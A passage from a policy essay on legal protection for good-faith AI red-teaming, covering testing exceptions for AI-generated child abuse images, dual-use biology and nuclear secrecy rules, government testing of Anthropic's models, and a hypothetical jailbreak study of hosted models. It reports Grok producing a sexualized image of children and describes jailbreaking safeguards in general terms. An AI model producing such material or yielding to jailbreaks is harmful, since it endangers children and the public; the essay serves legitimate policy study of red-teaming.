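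She thought a short bill had the best chance. Her model was the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies keep their reports of abuse material for longer and passed both houses of Congress without a recorded vote. But some people had opposed her because they thought a safe harbor would help big technology companies that deserved punishment.

On December 28, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, generated and shared a sexualized image of two young girls at a user's request, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*. Newser reported that Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings and a federal safe harbor in a January 2026 *New York Times* essay. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her complaint that current laws do not "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users.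 She did not accept the law as an excuse for xAI and thought the company could be doing more to make its models safer.

### Arkansas's exception

Arkansas has an exception for testing in its criminal law. The governor signed it on April 22, 2025, as part of Act 977, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences*. The act extends the state's ban on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images that an ordinary person would take for pictures of a real child.

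The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) exempts images generated in "adversarial testing conducted in good faith" to prevent, detect or reduce the risk that AI systems will produce such material. Testers must work in a "controlled environment" and "in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer". The exemption does not cover anyone who tests for "personal or exploitative purposes" or for reasons unrelated to legitimate safety testing.

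These conditions resemble the usual ones on intent and care, but Arkansas also limits who can use the exception. It protects only an "interactive computer service", a term from federal internet law that roughly means a business or system that gives many users access to a server. An AI company that hosts a model should qualify, but an academic running an open-weight model on her own laptop probably would not. She would also need to collaborate with a developer.

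The Arkansas legislature did not set rules on how many images testers may make, how they should store them or when they must destroy them. A court would have to infer those rules from the terms "good faith" and "controlled environment". The exception also does not bind federal prosecutors, so a company that met every condition could still face federal charges.

Other states can still copy it. A December 2025 executive order targeted many state AI laws, but Stanford CIS (2025), a center at Stanford Law School, concluded that the order appears to leave state laws on AI-made abuse material alone.

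### Authorized testers in the United Kingdom

On November 12, 2025, the British government proposed amending the Crime and Policing Bill so that ministers could authorize particular people to test AI models. Creating an indecent image of a child was already a crime in Britain, whether or not the child was real. A defendant could argue that she needed to make the image to prevent or investigate crime, but she had to prove it at trial. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the amendments through the House of Lords, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law blocked companies from testing or exposed them to "significant legal risk", so developers could not find out when their safeguards failed.

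Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, make regulations that give authorized testers a defense. The defense covers testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone has made or adapted the technology to do so. The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*.

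The power took effect on June 29, 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorize someone. There is no sign that they have done either, so a British company that tests for these images today still seems to run much the same risk as before.

The future defense could cover many offenses, including making and possessing abuse images, possessing extreme pornography, creating fake intimate images of adults, and possessing written guidance on abusing children. Hanson said the government wanted to allow tests of whether an AI model gives advice on grooming, so the scheme is meant for chatbots as well as image generators.

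### Safeguards still to come

The UK government expects to authorize AI developers and child protection charities. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, as an example. Ministers could also authorize civil servants, according to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The act does not require a tester to belong to an organization or have particular qualifications.

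Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect, but it will not vote on individual testers. The government's memorandum describes choosing testers and setting their conditions as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". Ministers can change, suspend or withdraw an authorization and charge fees to cover the cost of running the scheme.

Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" in the House of Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government has said that a group of experts in AI and child safety will help design them. The safeguards are meant to protect sensitive data, keep illegal images from leaking and support the wellbeing of the researchers who have to look at them. Most good-faith rules leave these handling questions open, and so does the act, which leaves the details to the regulations and to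 conditions set for each tester.

The act lets ministers create an offense, punishable only by a fine, for authorized testers who break the conditions of their authorization. A fine is a suitable penalty for carelessness. If ministers use this power well, a charity that stored its test images badly could face a fine rather than the penalties meant for people who abuse children.

The scheme permits testing but doesn't require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked about compulsory testing, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan replied in February 2026 that "no option is off the table". He made no commitment. Another part of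 the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers impose duties on AI services to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by December 31, 2026, unless they have already put forward draft regulations.

### The figures behind the scheme

The government justified the plan with figures from the IWF. Reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report refers to a web page, which may contain one image or many. However, the number of individual AI images and videos had fallen from 6,459 to 5,560, though more of them were in the most severe category.

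Later figures make the trend clearer. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the charity found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gives the rise in videos alone as 13 to 3,440. The IWF (2026) has since reported finding more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

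Children are also reporting more suspected fake images of themselves to a helpline run by the charity and Childline. It received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

These numbers show a growing problem, but they count what analysts found or children reported. They do not measure how much testing could have prevented. Mithani noted that many AI-made abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included pictures of real abuse. Nobody can recall those models, so testing before release would mostly help with new ones.

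### The European Union's ban

An amendment to the European Union's AI Act bans AI "nudification" apps and AI-made child abuse material from December 2, 2026. It is unclear how much testing the ban allows. The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, which should keep a developer's private tests outside the ban. That exclusion doesn't cover an outsider testing a model already on the market.

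A test that the AI Act doesn't cover could still break a country's criminal law, which determines whether making the image is an offense. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that people who provide a model in Germany, including researchers and company representatives, can face legal risk over abuse images that users create with it. German developers therefore have a strong reason to test a model before releasing it, but the AI Act would not excuse them if the test itself produced an illegal image.

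### Permission before the act

Most good-faith rules let anyone run a test and leave a prosecutor, court or company to judge it afterwards. Under the British scheme, the state decides beforehand who may test. Only authorized testers can use the new defense, however good another tester's motives and precautions are. Authorized testers do not have to persuade a jury that they meant well.

| | Arkansas | Pfefferkorn's suggested limit | United Kingdom |
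|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test | An online service working with an AI developer | A company's employees and contractors | Anyone a minister authorizes |
| Who selects the testers | The service and the developer | The company | The minister |
| Role of good faith | A court can judge it after the test | Depends on how Congress writes the law | The minister can consider it before authorizing anyone |

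When the output is illegal to create, there are good reasons to decide in advance whether a tester may produce it. An offender caught with abuse images can claim to have been testing a model, and a court may struggle to disprove it. If creating the image is itself the harm, a court that later finds the tester dishonest cannot undo that harm. Advance permission also lets officials set rules on storage and deletion before any images exist, and gives honest testers more certainty than a promise to consider their motives later.

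The same act keeps a defense based on purpose for a related offense. Section 72, which was not yet in force in August 2026, will make it a crime to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to create abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Defendants will have a defense if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A researcher who studied such a tool without authorization could therefore raise this defense, but she would need a separate one for any images she made with the tool.

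### Independent researchers

Requiring advance permission could exclude people who have often found problems that companies missed or did not want to discuss. Whoever grants permission could also use that power to keep out critics. Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned, might have little chance of becoming an authorized tester. Section 111 does not set criteria for choosing among applicants or create a right of appeal, though the regulations could add both.

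But there are better reasons to exclude people from this testing than from most AI research. Few studies need these images, and each additional person allowed to make them might leak or misuse them. Independent researchers can still study the problem indirectly, as Redmiles's team did. They could also design a test and have an authorized charity run it, so that they learn the failure rate without seeing any images.

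This reply works only if someone other than the developer can get permission. If Congress protected only a company's employees and contractors, xAI could decide who was allowed to test Grok. A British minister could authorize the IWF to test a model even if its developer objected. The IWF could do this freely with an open-weight model, but the operator of a hosted model could close the IWF's account. The defense cannot cover unauthorized access to a computer, so the IWF might also need the operator's consent to avoid a charge under the Computer Misuse Act.

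Outsiders would also need to hear about the results. An authorized tester could report how often a model's safeguards failed and whether the developer fixed them without releasing an image or a prompt. Ministers could make such reports a condition of authorization, but section 111 does not require them to.

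## Findings restricted by subject: pathogens and nuclear weapons

Rules about pathogens and nuclear weapons depend first on what a finding contains. A biologist who makes a virus more contagious to prepare for a pandemic faces the same review as one who does it out of curiosity. A journalist who works out how a hydrogen bomb functions can break the law without seeing a secret document. These rules are much older than AI chatbots, so people have some experience of how they work in practice.

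### Two studies of bird flu

In the fall of 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do.

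Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison combined a surface protein from H5N1 with genes from another flu virus. The hybrid killed none of the ferrets in the study, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 itself. The dispute that followed was about the teams' results rather than their motives.

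The board's 22 voting members and their advisers spent five and a half weeks on the papers, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. They weighed the benefits of sharing the work against the risk that someone would release a lethal new virus, by accident or on purpose. On November 21 they advised the journals to print the conclusions but withhold the methods and data. Only selected scientists would get the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. MLCommons later did much the same with jailbreaks, publishing the findings but restricting the methods.

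NSABB reversed its position four months later. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. NIH accepted the advice, and both papers appeared within three months.

Both teams had revised their papers before the board judged them again. The board had also heard from more flu experts and seen unpublished data on the disease and relevant security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). Its members now thought the papers did not seem to contain information that would "immediately enable misuse", as quoted by KFF. This is a narrower test than whether the information could ever help an attacker.

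Kawaoka thought the board had also come to understand the benefits better. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he said his team had been able to explain how few mutations separated the viruses then circulating from one that could spread between ferrets. Health officials needed to know what those mutations were to look for them in infected birds, so the details that might help an attacker also made the research useful.

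### Who would get the full version

A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 concluded that redacting the two papers was not workable, because no system existed for sharing the full versions and countries could not agree quickly enough on who would hold them, who could see them and under what conditions. The meeting recommended publishing both papers in full.

It was hard to limit the details to a small group, because the people with the best claim to them included vaccine researchers and laboratories in every country where H5N1 was infecting poultry. Some of those countries had supplied the virus samples that made such research possible. In December 2011, WHO warned that the studies could undermine a new agreement under which countries share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits, according to the titles in the National Academies' *Official Statements*. Refusing the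 results to a country that had supplied a sample would have given it a reason to stop sharing viruses, but every extra recipient made a leak more likely.

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as a controlled export under national law and made him apply for a license before he could send the revised version to *Science*.

An AI jailbreak is easier to share selectively, because only a few developers need the working prompt. This is less true of open-weight models, because thousands of businesses may run their own copies and each might want to test its defenses.

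By the time the board saw the papers, the teams had already created the viruses and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Only the scientists, their universities or the agencies funding them could have made an earlier decision about the risk.

### Listed agents and listed outcomes

The US government released a policy on dual-use research, which people could use for harm as well as good, on March 29, 2012, while the board was meeting. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012) reports that the policy informed the board's decision because it would ensure that officials considered the risks of current and future H5N1 studies. Much of biology is dual-use, so the government used two lists to narrow the policy's scope.

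The first list had 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu. The second had seven experimental outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it resist treatment. A project that combined an item from each list went to a further review of whether someone could directly misapply the results to cause a serious threat. Both H5N1 studies would have qualified for that review before their ferret experiments began.

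Federal agencies had to review the projects they funded. A second policy, published in 2014, required universities and other institutions to set up their own review committees. If a committee decided a project was dual-use research of concern, the institution had to work with the funding agency on a plan to reduce the risks. The plan could change the experiment or tighten laboratory security. It also covered how to communicate the results, including what to publish, when, and how widely. If the plan did not reduce the risks enough, the agency could ask the scientists to redact their paper, classify the work, or stop paying for it.

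The scientists and their institution therefore had to think about publication before they had results. None of the good-faith rules for software testing requires this, although the registration scheme that Longpre and colleagues proposed comes close.

### The 2024 policy and its replacement

The government has since changed the scope of the rules several times.

| Policy | What it covers | Who reviews the research |
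|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Any of 15 agents and toxins combined with any of seven outcomes | The funding agency and, from the 2014 policy, the institution |
| 2017 | Work expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | A panel in the funding department |
| 2024 | Longer lists of agents and outcomes, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution and the funding agency, with a departmental review for the second group |
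| 2026 | Any biological agent combined with any of seven outcomes, if the consequences could be serious | The institution, then a single federal review body |

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace it and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff viewed the 2024 policy, write that the government "quickly rescinded" it. The government released the policy's formal replacement, dated July 20, 2026, on July 28.

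The United States Government (2026) policy keeps nearly the same seven outcomes as the 2012 policy but drops the list of agents. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it both seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which the policy expressly defines to include an information hazard. Federal agencies may not fund any of this research.

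Research that only might produce such an outcome can still get federal money after several steps:

- The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could qualify, having considered informational as well as physical risks.
- A committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist weigh the risks and benefits and write a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. Its safeguards can include cybersecurity, limits on sharing information and warning a journal before submitting a paper.
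- A new federal body reviews the plan, normally within 90 days. Its members must include specialists in fields such as biosecurity, ethics and law enforcement, and must have no conflicts of interest.
- The institution checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

A scientist whose work unexpectedly enters the forbidden category must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognize and report this can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists say are not covered.

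The policy is much less strict about publication. Scientists must explain their precautions to a journal if it asks, and journals "could consider" a stricter review than usual. The United States Government can set conditions on sharing information when it funds a study, but the policy gives no official a general power to approve or block papers.

The policy allows 90 days to set up the review body and either 120 or 180 days, depending on the passage, for agencies to issue their guidance. The 180-day deadline falls in January 2027. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged under the 2025 order remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

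Dropping the list of agents meant that a scientist could no longer avoid review by choosing a pathogen that officials had not thought of. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the new approach as centered on the potential consequences of research. But scientists can't look up a study's consequences as easily as they can look up an agent's name. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would make it less clear which studies the government would support.

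The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese-language 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects the government had paused since 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Most of those projects seem unlikely to cause a pandemic.

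### Computational work and AI

The 2026 policy places few restrictions on AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if the research develops models or software or uses them to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that such research produced. A White House office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding.

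The policy therefore almost never covers a jailbreak test. The definition covers research "with a biological agent", and a chatbot's description of a virus is only text. Oddly, a tester who publishes an unverified recipe has nothing to submit for review, while a careful laboratory that wants to test whether the recipe works may need a federal panel's recommendation before it can get a grant.

The policy also binds only institutions that receive federal life sciences money, which must look for covered research they fund in other ways and report it every year. A company or individual with no such money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring this advice could affect future grants and contracts. The policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take legislation. The Center for Health Security (2025), a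 research center at Johns Hopkins, had already asked Congress to extend dual-use oversight to computational research and the private sector.

### Restricted data

The law on nuclear weapons applies to private citizens even if they have no grant. Under the Atomic Energy Act, restricted data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as highly enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't mention who produced the data. The lawyer Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government did not need to show that anyone had previously classified the information or leaked it.

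The act forbids people to communicate restricted data "with reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. This standard depends on what the person could foresee, so someone who wants only to inform the public can still have reason to believe that a foreign government will benefit. The act has a separate, harsher offense for people who intend either result.

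The current regulations, *eCFR's Nuclear Classification and Declassification (2018)*, narrow this broad category. They list subjects that are generally restricted, such as detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material, and subjects that generally are not, such as basic physics and the civilian fuel cycle apart from uranium enrichment. New information that meets the definition is presumed restricted until an Energy Department official decides whether to classify it. The official must consider how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists or other countries build a weapon, and how much the public would gain from publication. The official cannot classify it if the need for secrecy is in significant doubt.

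Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private people produced without a government contract. They must do so in writing and announce it publicly, though the announcement need not give details. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) classified elements of a new uranium enrichment process that Australian scientists had developed. Secrecy News (2001) reported that this was the first public notice of its kind and that the owners did not contest it. In a correction, FAS reported that an official had later recalled at least one other case, involving a similar laser technology.

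### *United States v. Progressive*

The best-known attempt to enforce the act against private citizens began in February 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small magazine, sent the Energy Department an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to verify the technical details. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote the article, and his editors wanted to show that government secrecy was futile and kept citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons.

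The department replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued. On March 26, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which he believed was the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

Morland said he had worked from public sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that some of the information was public, but found that Morland's article brought it together more accurately and completely than anything in print. Warren also found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognize what was relevant and make the right guesses.

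Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner. He did not think that anyone could build one from the article, since that takes an advanced industrial base and many scientists. He reasoned that wrongly granting an injunction would harm free speech but could be corrected, whereas wrongly refusing one might contribute to a nuclear war. He also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

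That last argument, which separates the fact from the method, is a good one for many hazardous findings. It was weaker here because Morland was arguing that outsiders could work out the secret, and the details were his evidence. A tester who withholds a chatbot's answer has the same difficulty proving that the answer was dangerous.

A more serious problem with the argument from unequal risks is that it can justify suppressing almost anything if the possible harm is large enough, however unlikely that harm is. Warren himself remarked that patriotic and intelligent experts had reached opposite conclusions about this article.

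The judge offered both sides a panel of five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two media representatives, but the magazine declined. It later asked him to lift the injunction, arguing that the three key concepts were already public, and he refused (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, 1979). According to MTSU, the government dropped the case only after newspapers had published the secret, and the magazine then printed the article. No higher court decided whether the government can constitutionally stop private citizens from publishing information they worked out for themselves.

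### When a chatbot supplies the expertise

Like Morland, a chatbot can select relevant facts from a vast literature, combine them and guess at what is missing, and it can do this for someone who has none of his knowledge. By Warren's reasoning, an answer assembled entirely from public sources could still be restricted data if the combination was new and accurate.

A tester who obtained such an answer probably couldn't judge its accuracy, and the people who could are not allowed to tell her. U.S. federal regulations prohibit anyone with access to restricted data from confirming or expanding on the accuracy of suspected restricted data in the open literature, because a comment could do more damage than the original text. The magazine's request for fact-checking shows another risk of asking.

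The offense concerns communication, so her safest course would be to tell the developer only that the safeguard had failed and keep the answer to herself. Sending the full answer to the developer gives a foreign country much less obvious help than posting it online, but the act has no exception for responsible disclosure. Good-faith testers who find a software flaw can usually resolve their doubts by reporting everything, but a full report on nuclear weapons may itself create a legal problem.

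### How the government tests Claude on nuclear weapons

For these reasons, nuclear testing of AI models works best when the government does it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet first and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment.

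Under the arrangement, people who already know the secrets run the tests. They can ask dangerous questions and recognize correct answers without sharing either with the company. Telling the company enough to improve its safeguards is harder.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations automatically.

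They then had to test the classifier without sharing users' private conversations with the agency or classified material with the company. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

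In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Roughly three-quarters of the prompts were therefore worrying, leaving perhaps 80 harmless ones. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 1 or 2% could easily flag none of them. In ordinary use, where almost nobody asks how to build a bomb, that rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

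Anthropic found false alarms when it used the classifier on a share of Claude's real conversations. News from the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled these harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

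All these figures describe the classifier, not what the NNSA's testers managed to get out of Claude, so the public cannot tell how much nuclear information the models contained or how often their safeguards failed. Firstpost noted in 2024 that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings, and Anthropic's later account does not include any either. Some of that secrecy is necessary, but a failure rate on a secret set of questions would give an attacker little help, especially if the company has since replaced the model.

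Government testing has since spread to other agencies. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the National Security Agency, which specializes in electronic intelligence, had a key role in a new federal testing program. Participation is voluntary, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

### What subject rules do well and badly

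With a list of restricted subjects, an honest researcher can know before she begins whether her work needs review. Under the 2012 policy, a scientist planning to make bird flu more transmissible did not have to guess whether a court would later approve of her motives, and she could not avoid review by describing them well. AI companies could similarly require a plan for storing and reporting the answers from any test that seeks detailed help with a listed pathogen, whoever runs it.

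Review by outsiders also reduces the conflict of interest that weakens company safe harbors. The federal review body must exclude people with a stake in the research. The nuclear regulations go further and forbid officials to classify information to hide a violation of the law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. No comparable rule binds an AI company that redacts an assessor's report, although Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has a narrower rule about unfavorable findings.

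The gaps in these restrictions are largest where AI testing takes place. Dual-use policy has always relied mainly on the government's power as a funder, so it has little effect on hobbyists or on AI companies that don't need government money. Nuclear law applies regardless of funding, but it covers only nuclear weapons. Biology has no equivalent of restricted data, so no such rule stops a private tester from publishing a chatbot's advice on a pathogen merely because of its subject.

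Lists can also reveal what officials fear. The seven outcomes in the biology policies are too general to help an attacker much or to settle many hard cases. A more detailed list would be more useful to both researchers and attackers. For this reason, the Energy Department restricts its classification guides to people who need them, even when the contents are not classified. Enforcement can reveal just as much. To stop Morland's article, the government submitted a statement from the physicist Hans Bethe that the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons. Anyone who read the court's opinion could therefore tell that Morland was largely right.

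The NNSA's list of warning signs is a compromise between these aims. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry group so that they could build similar classifiers. An independent tester doesn't get the list and has to decide for herself which nuclear questions are too dangerous to ask.

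## One jailbreak study judged by each test

The same study can pass some tests of good faith, fail others and fall outside the scope of the rest. To make these differences easier to see, this section applies every test to one study. The study and its figures are hypothetical.

### The hypothetical study

A team at an American university wants to know whether a hosted model will help someone work with a dangerous pathogen. The researchers sign up for ordinary accounts, whose terms forbid such questions, and do not ask the company for permission. They get past the safeguards and collect 400 answers. Experts read all of them and judge 12 materially useful, meaning they would save a capable attacker real effort. The team then finds the same flaw in three other companies' hosted models and in one open-weight model.

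The team is fairly careful. It deletes the 388 answers that the experts dismissed and encrypts the other 12. Two weeks after its last test, it sends the method to all five developers. It waits another 90 days and then publishes the failure rate, without any prompts or answers.

Twelve of the 400 answers were useful, a rate of 3%. If the answers are independent of one another, the true rate probably lies between about 1.7% and 5.2%. Even at 3%, someone who asked 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one useful answer, but without expert help they might not know which one it was. An attacker who stole all 400 answers would have the same problem. Because the team encrypted only the 12 useful answers, though, anyone who breaks into that file learns which ones they are. The experts' scores would also reveal this, so they need as much protection as the answers.

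### Results under each test

The rows on foreign law show the result if the team and the servers had been in the country whose law is applied. The rows on HackerOne and IBM show the result if the AI developers had adopted HackerOne's or IBM's terms.

| Test | Intent | Harm limits | Disclosure | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201, as the Copyright Office read it in 2024 | — | — | — | A court | Does not apply: the prompts are probably not circumvention |
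| Security research exemption | Unclear: covers only security flaws | Probably met | Probably met | A court | Not needed, and unavailable for hosted models without the operator's authorization |
| AI exemption refused in 2024 | Met | Probably met | Probably met | A court | Never became law; the draft also required authorization |
| Justice Department policy on computer crime | Unclear: covers only security flaws | Probably met | Probably met | Federal prosecutors | Good faith probably never comes up, because the accounts were valid |
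| Belgium | Met | Doubtful: 400 answers may be more than necessary | Failed: the full report was due within 72 hours | Prosecutors and courts | Protection probably not needed, but lost if it was |
| Portugal | Met | Doubtful, for the same reason | Failed: notice was due immediately | Prosecutors and courts | Protection lost, which matters only if the accounts did not permit jailbreaks |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | No general defense for research | — | — | A court | Unclear: depends on whether the operator consented to this kind of access |
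| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Met | Probably met | Met | Each company | No lawsuit from the companies, but they could still close the accounts |
| IBM's safe harbor | Unclear: covers only security flaws | Failed: the team kept going after confirming the flaw | Failed: the team did not stop and report | The company | No protection |
| EU code of practice | — | — | — | The company | Does not apply: no company selected the team |
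| Biology jailbreak bounties | — | — | — | The company | Does not apply: the team did not join one |
| Rules on child abuse images | — | — | — | A court or minister | Does not apply to text about a pathogen |
| 2026 US policy on dangerous biology research | — | — | — | The university and a federal body | Does not apply: nobody worked with a biological agent |
| Atomic Energy Act | — | — | — | The Energy Department and courts | Does not apply to pathogens |

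The biology policy does not apply because the team handled only text, even though the study concerns a pathogen and the university may well receive federal life sciences money.

The AI exemption that the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers proposed would have suited the team's purpose better than any other copyright rule, but it too would have required the operators' authorization.

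Most of these outcomes would be the same even if the experts had found all 400 answers worthless, because they depend on whether the accounts were valid, how soon the team sent its report, and what each company had promised. Danger to the public affects the outcome mainly through requirements such as "designed to avoid harm", which a team can probably satisfy by encrypting its files and publishing only a percentage.

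The results can also differ between companies, because one developer's safe harbor does not bind the other three that run hosted models. One company might thank the team and another might ban it for sending the same prompts.

### Keeping the answers or publishing the method

Suppose the team keeps all 400 answers with the experts' scores so that other scholars can check the work. This would make a leak more likely and more damaging, but few of the tests would give a different result. The copyright exemption restricts only storage that facilitates infringement, and HackerOne's statement does not mention storage. A prosecutor might argue that the team had not worked in a manner designed to avoid harm, but would first have to show that the team's access was unauthorized.

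Belgium and Portugal do require deletion, though for the open-weight model Portugal's deadline might never arrive.

Now suppose the team deletes the answers but prints its working prompts in the paper before the companies have responded. Anyone who reads the paper can then collect fresh answers. A company that had adopted HackerOne's statement could reasonably say that the research was not carried out in a manner designed to avoid harm. Belgium would require its cybersecurity authority's consent to publish. But if none of the companies has a safe harbor to withdraw, no American test in the table forbids publication itself. The companies could ban the researchers or sue them for breaking the terms of service, as they already could after the first prompt.

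By contrast, a team that had joined Anthropic's bounty program could not publish its jailbreak without express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote the program's terms, which extend this restriction to jailbreaks that no longer work ("even resolved ones"). They also find it unclear whether such agreements let a participant warn the other companies whose models have the same flaw.

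### A refusal, or an illegal image

If the team asks the first company for permission and the company refuses, little changes in the United States, because the terms already forbade the questions and prosecutors may not bring a case solely over a breach of them. A clear written order to stop using the service would matter much more. If the team received one and then opened new accounts, its access would probably count as unauthorized.

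They would only then need the Justice Department's good-faith policy and have to argue that a model's willingness to discuss pathogens is a security flaw. The company's letter has made the study much riskier for the researchers without making the 12 answers any more dangerous. Meanwhile, they could keep testing the open-weight model, which they can run on their own computer without anyone's permission.

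Replacing the text with pictures makes the largest difference. Suppose the team tests an image generator, and 12 of its 400 outputs are sexual images of children. In the United States, the researchers may have committed a crime each time the generator produced one, and a safe harbor from the company cannot excuse it. The narrow federal defense for possession would not help a team that had made 12 images and shown them to a panel of experts. Arkansas's exception would probably not cover a university team acting without a developer, and federal prosecutors could ignore it anyway. In Britain, the team would need a minister's authorization, which does not seem to be available yet.

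Even reporting such images can be legally risky. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found guidance on these images in only one. A conscientious researcher who attached them as evidence to a report in one of the other systems might commit a further offense.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

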